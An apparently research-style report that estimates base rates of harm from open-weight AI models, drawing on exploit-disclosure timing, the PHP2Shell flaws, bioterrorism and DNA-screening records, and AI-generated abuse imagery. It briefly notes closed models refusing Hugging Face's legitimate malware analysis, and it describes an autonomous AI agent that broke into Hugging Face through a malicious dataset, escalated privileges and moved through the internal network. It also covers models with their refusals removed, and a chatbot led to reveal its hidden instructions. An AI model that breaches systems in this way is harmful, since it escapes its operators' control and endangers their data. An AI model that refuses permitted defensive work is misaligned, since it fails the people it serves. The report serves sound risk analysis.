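Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) reports an analysis of 473 flaws that attackers had used. When exploit code came out before the patch, attackers gained 47 days on average, and the early release did not make companies feel more urgency to fix the problem. Kenna sold software for prioritising patches, but the Cyentia Institute did the analysis, as Kenna's *Prioritization to Prediction v6* explains. Kenna's *Prioritization to Prediction v7*, which covers several hundred organisations, finds that defenders stay ahead most of the time if the patch comes first, but largely lose that lead if the exploit does. Bellis writes in *How security teams can prevent a 47-day patching handicap* that exploits rarely precede the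 patch, because vendors fix most flaws before the official record appears.

Even when a patch comes out before an exploit, many machines remain vulnerable. *The Attack of the Clones* (2015) covers patching on 8.4 million computers for 1,593 flaws in ten popular Windows programs. Typically, no more than 14% of vulnerable machines had the patch when an exploit appeared. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) traced the histories of 63 threats by watching internet traffic for two years. They concluded that coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the vendor and waits before making it public, works less well across diverse vendors than people had thought.

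Supporters of open attack tools argue that defenders need them more than attackers do. Metasploit, a free collection of exploits that H. D. Moore released in 2003, lets a company test whether its systems are vulnerable and whether a patch has worked. A successful test can also persuade a manager who ignored a written warning. Skilled criminals can build their own tools, but a hospital's IT department usually can't. The argument is plausible, and companies use such tools routinely, but the best evidence on timing doesn't favour publishing them early. A defender can test a patch only once it exists, so most of the benefit remains if the exploit comes out a few weeks after the patch. The argument is strongest for old flaws and for tools that mainly demonstrate known weaknesses.

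Developers of open models can copy part of this practice by giving defenders access before publishing the weights. The delay helps if defenders use it to find and fix flaws. But unlike work on a single patch, this work has no finish date, because defenders can't fix every flaw the model might be used to find.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP powers about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers found several bugs in it in 2024, which stayed unfixed because the researchers thought nobody could exploit them. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, likewise reports that a small team of maintainers had known of the problem. In 2026 the security company Calif, with help from AI, built working exploits for two of the flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell.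 The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before it released patches to everyone on 21 October.

Many experts, including Whittaker, expected a wave of mass hacking. Arghire (2026) put the number of potentially affected systems on the open internet at more than 22.6 million in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*. Attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Someone had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

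The number of attempts depends heavily on what one counts. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions by 22 October, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counts sources and lists 1,187 internet addresses in the first five days, with no acceleration after the Friday. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a laboratory in Delft recorded more than 50,000 requests from about 600 addresses. It also reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, then said two days later that it couldn't confirm the link.

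Confirmed harm was much smaller. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) cites at least six successful exploitations counted by the monitoring company GreyNoise and 24 compromised firewalls described by the security company Dream. Dream blamed a Chinese group, which had targeted 240 of about 19,000 firewalls and broken into a tenth of those targets. In 22 cases, the group only left itself a way back in. It took passwords and keys from the other two firewalls, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

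If none of these cases overlap, attackers are known to have compromised about 30 systems out of 22.6 million, or 1.3 per million, in the first nine days. The true figure is certainly higher, since careful intruders leave few signs. The count also omits disruption from precautions, such as Japanese banks going offline and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily restricting access to their sites. A forecaster would have to decide whether to include such self-imposed losses in the cyber question.

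The two teams known to have reliable exploits, Calif and Trail of Bits, did not release them, and the public exploits appeared not to work, as the security analyst Adrian Sanabria noted at the time. The case therefore does not prove that publishing exploits is safe. Defenders had a patch, the largest hosts had a head start, and most attackers lacked a usable tool. Whittaker attributes the outcome to the secrecy largely holding and the flaws being hard to exploit, which he counts as luck. An open model as capable as the one Calif used would remove some of that luck, because anyone could use it to do the difficult work.

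On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire) reported a new flaw that reopened the route the patch had closed. By then people were arguing over whether the alarm had been justified, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) discussed that question in December. The outcome can't settle it, because someone who gave mass hacking a 20% chance in October may have been well calibrated, and the warnings probably made companies patch sooner.

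### One exploit against a supply of them

How fast an exploit loses value depends on how fast people install the patch. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines get the patch every *h* days, the share still open after *t* days is

2^(−*t*/*h*).

If the number of unpatched machines halves every 30 days, an exploit that arrives 30 days after the patch works on 50% of machines, and one that arrives after a day works on 98%. A model that quickly turns a patch into an exploit therefore roughly doubles the exposure, even if it never finds a new flaw. GLM-5.3 has already done this with Firefox fixes.

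A model that finds new flaws changes the calculation more. With the same half-life, a flaw stays open on a machine for an average of 43 days after the patch comes out. If attackers get one new exploit a month, each on the day its patch comes out, the average machine has about 1.4 usable flaws at any time. A forecaster who applied the fading record of a single exploit to M would underestimate the harm in the later years of the five-year window.

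But defenders can use the same model. Whether that helps depends on how often the two sides find the same flaws. Ablon (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 for flaws that were not publicly known when the exploit developers found them. In a typical year, outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile, and a flaw stayed secret for almost seven years on average. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated 15% to 20% a year from other data. At either rate, a defender who fixes a hundred flaws removes few of those that a particular attacker knows about.

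Those figures come from people working by hand. If attackers and defenders run the same model on the same program, they will probably find many of the same flaws, so whoever runs it first gains more than before. This favours large software companies, which can scan their own code before a release and repair it centrally, but it does little to protect old routers whose makers have gone out of business.

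Attackers currently seem to have the advantage over defenders. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026, July draft) concludes that AI is very good at finding and exploiting flaws, that there has been only some progress in using it to secure software, and that attackers may keep their advantage for some time. For open models, Rescorla recommends dealing with the effects of misuse instead of trying to prevent it. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists defensive uses of AI, such as checking code and spotting unusual network traffic, but notes that these systems raise false alarms and that attackers can learn to evade them.

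For the five-year cyber forecast, these differences are mostly reasons to use a higher rate than the one for a single published exploit. The main reason to use a lower marginal rate is that attackers will soon be able to get the same supply from other models. In either case, harm would still require a target with unpatched systems and attackers willing to cause damage on the scale of NotPetya. The exploit record provides more evidence about unpatched systems than about attackers' willingness.

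## Gene synthesis and published pathogen genomes

A person can use working exploit code the day they download it, but they would need materials, a laboratory and considerable skill to do any harm with the downloaded genome of a dangerous virus. Gene synthesis turns a sequence stored as text into physical DNA. A customer sends a company a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Laboratories order DNA this way every day for work on vaccines, enzymes and diagnostic tests, and some now have benchtop machines that make it on site.

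This is why gene synthesis was the closest match for the third test question, about a deliberate epidemic. Like a published genome, an open model would give its user information, but the user would still have to carry out the physical steps.

### Three disputed publications

In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's group at Stony Brook, New York, reported that it had made live poliovirus from commercially supplied DNA, using the virus's published sequence. Wimmer called the work a warning that terrorists no longer needed a natural sample. Dave Weldon, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution criticising the journal *Science* for printing what he considered a blueprint for terrorists. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the result did not surprise virologists. Researchers had worked out the sequence in 1981 and soon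 afterwards produced live virus from a DNA copy. The 2002 paper therefore added little to what experts could already do, though it changed the policy debate.

Three years later, American researchers completed the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed around 50 million people, and rebuilt the virus. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy called the publication "extremely foolish" in *The New York Times* and compared the genome to the design of a weapon of mass destruction. The US government's biosecurity advisers had reviewed the work and decided that its value for vaccines and surveillance outweighed the risk. Some of that value materialised in 2010, when experiments on mice suggested that the 2009 swine flu vaccine also protects against the 1918 virus.

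The third dispute was over horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not known to harm people. In January 2018, David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a paper describing how they had synthesized the virus. A drug company hoped the work would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons policy, argued that the world had little need for such a vaccine and that the paper made it easier to recreate smallpox. Evans thought somebody would have shown this was possible sooner or later, and he thought governments should plan for it.

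No known attack has used a synthesised virus. Most of the critics gave neither a date nor a probability, so nobody can score their warnings. The lack of a known attack in the 24 years since the poliovirus paper is only weak evidence for the defenders' view, because for most of that time very few people could have repeated the work.

One forecast from the period did include a number, a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. It came from a 2005 survey of experts, which Righetti (2025) cites in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out a series of chlorine attacks in 2007, so the predicted event did occur in the literal sense, though few of the experts can have been thinking of chlorine.

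Warnings can also cause harm. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then started a programme, but it never produced a usable weapon.

### What the databases count

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, maintains the main record of attacks by non-state groups. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports that the record includes 593 events from 1990 to 2024 in which people with an ideological motive used, sought or planned to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. About 132 of these events (22.3%) involved a biological agent. Only 284 of the 593 were attacks or attempted attacks, and 28 of those used a biological agent.

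Several other published counts come from earlier editions of the same database. The edition that Binder and Ackerman (2019) describe in *Pick Your POICN* had 517 events up to 2017, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* counts 107 bioterrorist incidents among them. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* found 123 biological events among 565 up to 2020. These three figures are therefore not independent evidence. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives a count of terrorist attacks since 1970, and *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses a list from a 2015 risk assessment that separates terrorism from ordinary crime.

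| Source | What it counts | Period | Number | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Biological attacks and attempts | 1990–2024 | 28 | 0.8 |
| Binder | All biological events, including plots | 1990–2024 | about 132 | 3.8 |
| *A Descriptive Analysis* | All biological events, including plots | 1990–2020 | 123 | 4.0 |
| Combating Terrorism Center | Bioterrorist incidents, including plots | 1990–2017 | 107 | 3.8 |
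| *From pandemics to preparedness* | Terrorist attacks with biological agents | 1970–2019 | 33 | 0.7 |
| *Existential Risk* | Bioterrorism incidents | 1972–2014 | 42 | 1.0 |
| *Existential Risk* | Biological crimes without a political aim | 1990–2015 | 24 | 1.0 |

The counts are fairly consistent once plots are separated from attacks, at about four events a year with plots included and about one without them.

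Neither figure measures how often people try to start epidemics. About half of START's biological events involved toxins, poisons such as ricin that can't spread between people, and every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has used a toxin. Anthrax, which accounts for many of the other events, doesn't normally spread between people either. As far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever released a virus that spreads easily among people. A forecaster who multiplies one attack a year by some chance of a pandemic is counting poisoned letters as attacks that could have caused one.

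Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, made the most serious known attempt at biological terrorism. It had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific degrees. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax around Tokyo, but investigators never linked a death to either. The anthrax used in one attack was a harmless strain. The cult's chemical weapons were more effective, and the sarin attack killed 13 people.

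The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and sickened 17 others. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, only this attack caused any deaths. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the material, training and equipment. This fits Binder's finding that sophisticated biological cases are extremely uncommon and limited to crimes involving insiders.

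### Plots that leave no record

START's researchers use only public sources, mainly press reports and court records. Countries differ greatly in what they publish. The United States accounts for 21% of all events, and Binder suspects that it leads among named individuals mostly because its courts are open. China reported 22 events by one group in 1998 and only two others in 35 years. Some cases become public years later, so the counts for the most recent years are always too low.

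The Global Terrorism Database, another START project, has similar gaps. *Regional Variation in Causes of Injuries among Terrorism Victims* notes that the database relies on media reports and probably misses some attacks in countries without a free press, though not many overall. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* notes that its chemical data also omit failed and undetected incidents.

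Abandoned plots are the hardest to count. A group that gives up early may never commit a crime that anyone notices, and if its members turn to bombs, the police and the press will call them bombers. START knows of 32 plots to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that the plotters abandoned, and at least 12 of these led to a plot with conventional weapons. Binder thinks that many successful bombers may have considered such weapons first, but nobody has shown this. Officials may also keep the details of foiled plots secret to protect their sources.

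By definition, START's main database also excludes states, which have run by far the largest biological weapons programmes, although the third test question covers them. It omits purely criminal acts too, including four of the five toxin attacks on US presidents since 2012. In 1997, farmers in New Zealand illegally imported a rabbit virus that the government had refused to approve for pest control, and started an epidemic among the country's rabbits. This case would not belong in a terrorism database either, but it may be the clearest example of private citizens starting an epidemic on purpose, and it involved no synthetic DNA.

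The missing attempts hardly affect the historical rate of deliberate epidemics, because an epidemic that killed 10,000 people would be hard to overlook, even if its cause were in doubt. But they matter a great deal to a forecast about M. Suppose M raises each group's chance of starting an epidemic from almost nothing to 1%. If two groups a year try, the chance of at least one success in five years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If twenty groups a year try, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Either number of attempts is consistent with there having been no successes so far, because each group's chance was almost nothing without M.

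### Suppliers who can refuse an order

A company that makes DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, ask who the customer is and refuse to sell. Nobody can screen the use of an open model in this way. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the main chokepoint, where a digital sequence becomes physical material.

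Some gene synthesis firms were screening orders by the early 2000s. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a small, harmless piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London, and the embarrassment helped spread screening. Five large firms formed a consortium with common rules in 2009, and the US government published voluntary guidance the next year. By 2024 large suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a test that year in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped material they should have stopped.

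A US policy issued on 5 November 2026 will require anyone with federal funding for the life sciences to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). These suppliers must screen orders with software that a government institute has tested, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding for up to five years.

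The policy exempts private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that these include the laboratories that do roughly a quarter of American research on human pathogens. An attacker is also unlikely to have federal funding, so the policy will stop one only if suppliers apply the same checks to all customers. They are not required to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend the requirement to the whole market, but neither had passed by mid-November.

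Other countries have gone no further. Mehta and Hopkins report that Britain has voluntary guidance, that the European Union expects to adopt a binding law in 2027 and that a bill in New Zealand has stalled. China has no national rule, although its largest suppliers have joined the industry consortium. In 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese report on the American policy, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says that screening can't stop people who obtain a dangerous pathogen without using synthetic DNA. She supports screening but wants more spent on vaccines and on preparing hospitals.

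By 2030, the funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). These goals give some idea of how much remains to be done.

For the epidemic question, this bottleneck applies to M as well. M is free to download, but a user who wanted to make a virus from its sequence would still have to get DNA from the same suppliers as anyone else. The suppliers' power to refuse customers is therefore a weaker reason to adjust the record upwards than it first appears. Screening can also improve after a release. A government can still pass S. 3741 even though it can't recall M, and the forecaster should allow for that in the later years of the five-year window.

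### Two readings of a quiet record

Many people infer from this history that biological attacks are rare because they are hard, and that information was never the main difficulty. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of its 2024 report on open weights, says that information on weapon design may not be the highest barrier, since an attacker also needs materials, expertise and equipment. Aum Shinrikyo's failure supports this view, because the group had money and scientists. The trend since 2000 also supports it, because START's count of events has generally fallen while DNA became far cheaper and the number of public genomes grew enormously. If publishing genomes were enough to produce attacks, the count should have risen.

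On the opposite reading, all these facts are true but don't apply to a world with capable models. Righetti names three barriers that keep lone attackers from causing epidemics today: finding a suitable virus, learning the laboratory skills and planning the operation. All three are largely matters of knowledge, which an AI model might supply. If it did, the past would show only how rare such attacks were when attackers had no expert to ask. Aum's failure fits this reading too, because an experienced adviser might have noticed that its anthrax was harmless.

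Some people who build the models now support this second view. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for compulsory DNA screening, along with Nobel laureates and DNA manufacturers, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a notice from FAI, one of the organisers. The signatories see "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will "meaningfully erode", in a passage quoted by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026). Some signatories have an interest in screening. Manufacturers that already screen would like their competitors to bear the same cost, and screening DNA orders takes some pressure off AI companies to restrict their models. But AI companies also have reasons not to advertise this danger, so the warning deserves some weight.

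Screening can't be the main reason that no attack with a synthesised virus followed the poliovirus paper, because few suppliers screened in the years just after it and 36 of 38 failed a test two decades later. More likely, few people have the skill, and hardly any of those who do want to kill strangers. M could change how many people have the skill but would do much less to change how many of them want to kill.

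The data do not show how much each reason contributed. START also keeps a file on 541 individuals who used or sought such weapons, which could show whether people with training get further than people without it, but the level of education is unknown for 393 of them. Of the other 148, 54 had some postgraduate education, so at least a few educated people do try, but most people in the file were interested in chemicals.

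The strong-bottleneck reading is more convincing about intent. Thousands of virologists could do serious harm and, as far as anyone knows, none has started an epidemic on purpose. But as with scientific software, the record of trained people is weak evidence about those who would acquire the skill through M. The second reading is more convincing about the chance that an attempt succeeds, at least for a model that can teach practical laboratory work. Models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant help in one laboratory trial, but that result may not hold for M. Righetti, who models intent and success separately, estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1% if AI could teach practical laboratory work and help with planning.

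This class is nearly useless for the other two test questions. Making abusive images requires no materials or supplier, so a forecast based on gene synthesis, which has little recorded harm, would be far too low. For a cyberattack, which requires no laboratory, the nearest equivalent of a DNA supplier is a cloud company that rents out the chips for running a very large model. That company could check its customers, but attackers with their own hardware, or access to someone else's, wouldn't need to rent chips.

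For the epidemic question, the forecaster should use this class to estimate the number of attempts and list the remaining barriers, but it can't provide the final probability. No non-state group is known to have started an epidemic since 1970 that killed 10,000 people, but 56 years without such an event are compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate of up to about 5% a year, or a 23% chance over five years. Hardly anyone believes the rate is that high, but the reasons for a lower figure come from knowledge of the steps and of who is willing to attempt them.

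## Earlier open releases of AI models

Like the test model M, earlier open releases are open-weight models, so a forecaster can compare them with M directly instead of relying on an analogy with ciphers or DNA. They are the best guide to forecasting abusive sexual imagery, which followed quickly from the release of an open image model. For cyberattacks and epidemics they are much weaker evidence, because until recently open models were hardly good enough to help with either.

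### Five releases and what followed

OpenAI's GPT-2 could write a few passable paragraphs. Stable Diffusion, from the start-up Stability AI, makes images from written descriptions. Meta gave its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked it about a week later. DeepSeek R1 was the first Chinese model to come close to the best American systems at reasoning.

| Release | Harm forecast at the time | Harm or misuse on record | Delay |
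|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February to November 2019 | Fake news, impersonation, spam | A student sent about 1,000 generated comments to a US government consultation as an experiment | 8 months |
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Pornography of real people, violent images | Nude images of celebrities, then sexual images of children | Days for celebrities, 7 to 9 months for the first known images of children |
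| LLaMA, leaked March 2023 | Spam, fraud, malware, harassment | Chinese military researchers described a chatbot built on an early Llama model | 15 months |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Help with biological weapons | A Chinese state arms maker presented a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek | About a month |
| Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, July and August 2026 | Serious cyberattacks | No billion-dollar incident or epidemic publicly traced to either by early December | Too early to tell |

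OpenAI itself forecast harms from GPT-2, but when it released the largest version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Members of Congress forecast harms from Stable Diffusion in a letter to the White House and from LLaMA in a letter to Meta. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that R1 had done worse than any other model his company had tested at withholding rare information about biological weapons, though he did not think it was dangerous yet. None of these forecasts included a probability or a date, and neither did most of the warnings about published genomes.

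Only the Stable Diffusion warning came true on a large scale. The two Chinese cases were not among the harms people had predicted, and it is debatable whether an army's use of a model counts as misuse. *Beyond the Binary* cites the Llama case to show how little a licence restrains users, since Meta's terms prohibited military use. Open release probably made no difference in the case of the DeepSeek vehicle, because the Chinese government could have obtained the model even if the company had kept it closed.

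One success in five warnings is not a base rate either, because the releases in the table were chosen for their fame and most open models never attracted a warning.

### Abusive sexual imagery

Stable Diffusion was released on 22 August 2022. Its weights had already leaked to the forum 4chan, and within days of the release TechCrunch reported that people there were using it to make nude images of celebrities. The best counts of AI-generated sexual images of children come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed. The IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) reports that the charity's analysts first saw AI-generated examples in spring 2023. They had only begun monitoring AI early that year, so offenders may well have started sooner.

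In September 2023, thirteen months after the release, users of one dark web forum posted 20,254 AI-generated images. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 of them criminal under British law.

That study was a snapshot of one forum. IWF's regular work gives a longer series:

| Period | Reports with realistic AI imagery | Still images | Videos |
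|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | – | – |
| 2024 | 193 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | – | 6,310 | – |

The figure for 2023 comes from IWF's count for that year, which also includes nine reports of unrealistic images, such as cartoons. Most of the later figures come from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, which gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the other counts from this total gives the number of still images in 2024. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports the latest count, which is 40% higher than the count for all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 total as 4,512 instead of 4,586, a difference too small to matter.

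Between 2024 and 2025, reports rose by 154% and videos by a factor of more than 260, but still images fell by about a third. The increase in the first half of 2026 is therefore smaller when measured against 2024 than against 2025, although at that pace the full year would still be about 80% above 2024. IWF warns that its totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. Its analysts also think that some offenders moved from images to videos, which would explain part of the fall in images.

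A count of files also doesn't measure their severity. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that 65% of the AI-generated videos found in 2025 were in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

AI-generated images still made up only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that IWF recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. A forecaster who measured them as a share of all abuse imagery would conclude that little had happened, while one who counted the files would see thousands of new ones each year.

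### The part played by open models

IWF does not break down its published counts by tool, so the evidence about open models comes mainly from what offenders say and share. In 2023 Dan Sexton, IWF's technology chief, told *The Guardian* that offenders were discussing which open-source models to use, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. TechInformed quotes IWF's finding of an "overwhelming" consensus on one open-source tool, which a forum user advised others to run on their own computers. A BBC investigation in June 2023 found people selling abuse images made with Stable Diffusion.

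Offenders also trade small add-on files that fine-tune an image model to depict a particular child or act. Making one takes a few dozen pictures and an ordinary computer. In December 2025 the IWF found 202 such customised models on one dark web forum, some based on known victims. This is stronger evidence than forum talk, because such an add-on is useless without the weights of the model it modifies.

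The videos are a second test of how quickly offenders adopt an open model. Several open video models came out in 2025, and IWF says they became popular with offenders "instantly". The Japan Times reports that IWF counted 1,286 AI-generated videos in the first half of that year, compared with two in the same months of 2024. The delay between release and adoption was therefore at most a few months, shorter than for still images, perhaps because offenders already had the communities and know-how.

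Attempts to fix the problem in later versions have had limited success. TechInformed mentions complaints on the dark web that a newer version of Stable Diffusion made sexual images harder to produce. The change evidently had some effect, but anyone with a copy of the old version could keep using it. Britain has since made it a crime to adapt or distribute models designed to produce abuse images, which may deter some people but can't remove existing copies.

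Closed models can also cause this harm when the developer's safeguards are poor. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, a hosted chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate is not comparable with IWF's counts because it used a much broader definition than British criminal law does. Still, because of Grok's output, nobody can attribute the whole increase in 2026 to open models.

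### A rate for the first test question

The question is how many victims per million inhabitants a national hotline will confirm in images that M generated in its first year. IWF's image counts don't directly give this number, because one child may appear in many files and some creators make large sets of images of the same child.

Reports from victims are a better starting point. Report Remove is a British service for children who want sexual images of themselves taken offline. It received 397 reports in 2025 of images that the children believed had been faked or manipulated, and 420 in the first half of 2026, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Britain has about 69 million people, so this is about 6 reports per million people in 2025 and, if the pace holds, about 12 per million in 2026.

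These figures cover every tool, including ordinary photo editing. If M made a tenth of the images, its share would be about 1.2 per million. The forecaster then has to add adult victims, whom Report Remove doesn't serve, and subtract children who reported more than once. Many victims never report or don't know the images exist, but they affect the answer only if the hotline finds them some other way. Tracing images to M is a larger problem, and the confirmed number of its victims may be a small fraction of the true number.

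All this assumes that M can make images. Many leading open models produce only text, so their marginal figure is zero. The figure will also be low for an image model that is only as good as the free ones already in circulation. It will be higher for a model that makes something easy for the first time, as the video models did.

### Criminals, propagandists and spies

For language models there is no equivalent of IWF's series, only individual cases that investigators happened to trace. The best-documented ones are from 2025.

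| Case | Open model | How investigators identified it | Include as misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese tool for monitoring protests abroad, February 2025 | Apparently Llama | Its developers used ChatGPT to work on the code, and OpenAI noticed | Probably |
| A criminal chatbot sold as WormGPT, June 2025 | Mixtral | The security company Cato Networks got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions | Yes |
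| LameHug, malware sent to Ukrainian officials, July 2025 | Qwen 2.5 Coder | The code contained the model's name | Yes |
| PromptLock ransomware, August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | The code contained the model's name | No, it was a research prototype |
| CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, September 2025 | Llama 3 | The security company Recorded Future analysed the network | Probably |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | None | OpenAI said that its own models were responsible | No |

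In the LameHug case, the model was easier to identify than the attacker. The malware sent requests to Qwen for commands to run on the victim's computer, but Ukraine's computer emergency team attributed the attack to a Russian military intelligence group with only moderate confidence. Qwen is an open model, but the malware used it through Hugging Face's hosted service rather than running a private copy.

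The CopyCop network is more relevant to the effect of open weights. Recorded Future found in 2024 that the network used OpenAI's models, and later that it had switched to versions of Llama 3 with the refusals removed. It ran these on its own machines, so no provider could block its text generation. This doesn't show that the network persuaded more people, since it was already producing plenty of articles before the switch.

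PromptLock shows why a forecaster should wait before counting a case. The security company ESET announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, three weeks after OpenAI released the model PromptLock used. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype. It harmed nobody, but it is good evidence that someone can build such ransomware quickly.

Terrorism provides even fewer cases, and no well-known attack has been publicly tied to an open model. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had consulted ChatGPT, which is closed. The FBI said that the suspect in the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had asked an AI chat program about explosives, but it did not name the program, so a forecaster can't tell whether the model was open or closed.

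### The Hugging Face break-in

The most prominent case of 2026 at first resembled the attacks that critics of open weights had predicted. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The agent got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software for processing uploads, then gained further privileges and moved through the internal network. It carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

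eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* noted that the company had not yet determined whether the attackers had used a hosted model or an open one without restrictions. Anyone compiling a list of harms from open models that week might reasonably have marked it as a possible case. Within days OpenAI had settled the matter. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent ran on a combination of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that the company had not released.

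The defenders did use an open model. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked requests to analyse malware. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). So the incident belongs in a forecast of cyber risk from AI in general, but it counts only as a benefit in a forecast for open weights.

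### Why private use goes uncounted

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on the misuse they see on their hosted models, but nobody has comparable logs for models run on private computers. Known cases could therefore greatly understate the share of misuse that involves open models. Suppose that criminals use open and closed models equally often, and that investigators learn of 10% of the misuse on closed services but only 0.5% of the misuse on private machines. Closed models would then account for about 95% of the known cases, and a reader of those cases would wrongly conclude that criminals avoid open models.

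The open-model cases in the table were discovered because of a mistake or special circumstance. The makers of the surveillance tool got help from a rival company's chatbot, and LameHug had to name its model to send it requests. A fraudster who copies text from a local model into an email leaves no such clue.

In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys published one of the few direct samples of private use of open models. They found about 175,000 computers running them through a program called Ollama and exposed to the internet, probably by mistake in most cases. They could read the standing instructions on about a quarter of the systems, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. That figure may be too high, because "could enable" is a loose standard, or too low, because careful criminals don't leave their computers exposed.

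Imagery is easier to count because offenders share it, but the counts are incomplete too. Euronews (2026) reports that the IWF calls its findings "a partial view" and believes the true amount is "significantly greater", since its analysts can't look behind paywalls or in encrypted spaces. The counts also miss anyone who makes images but never shares them.

### Forecasts of disaster that failed

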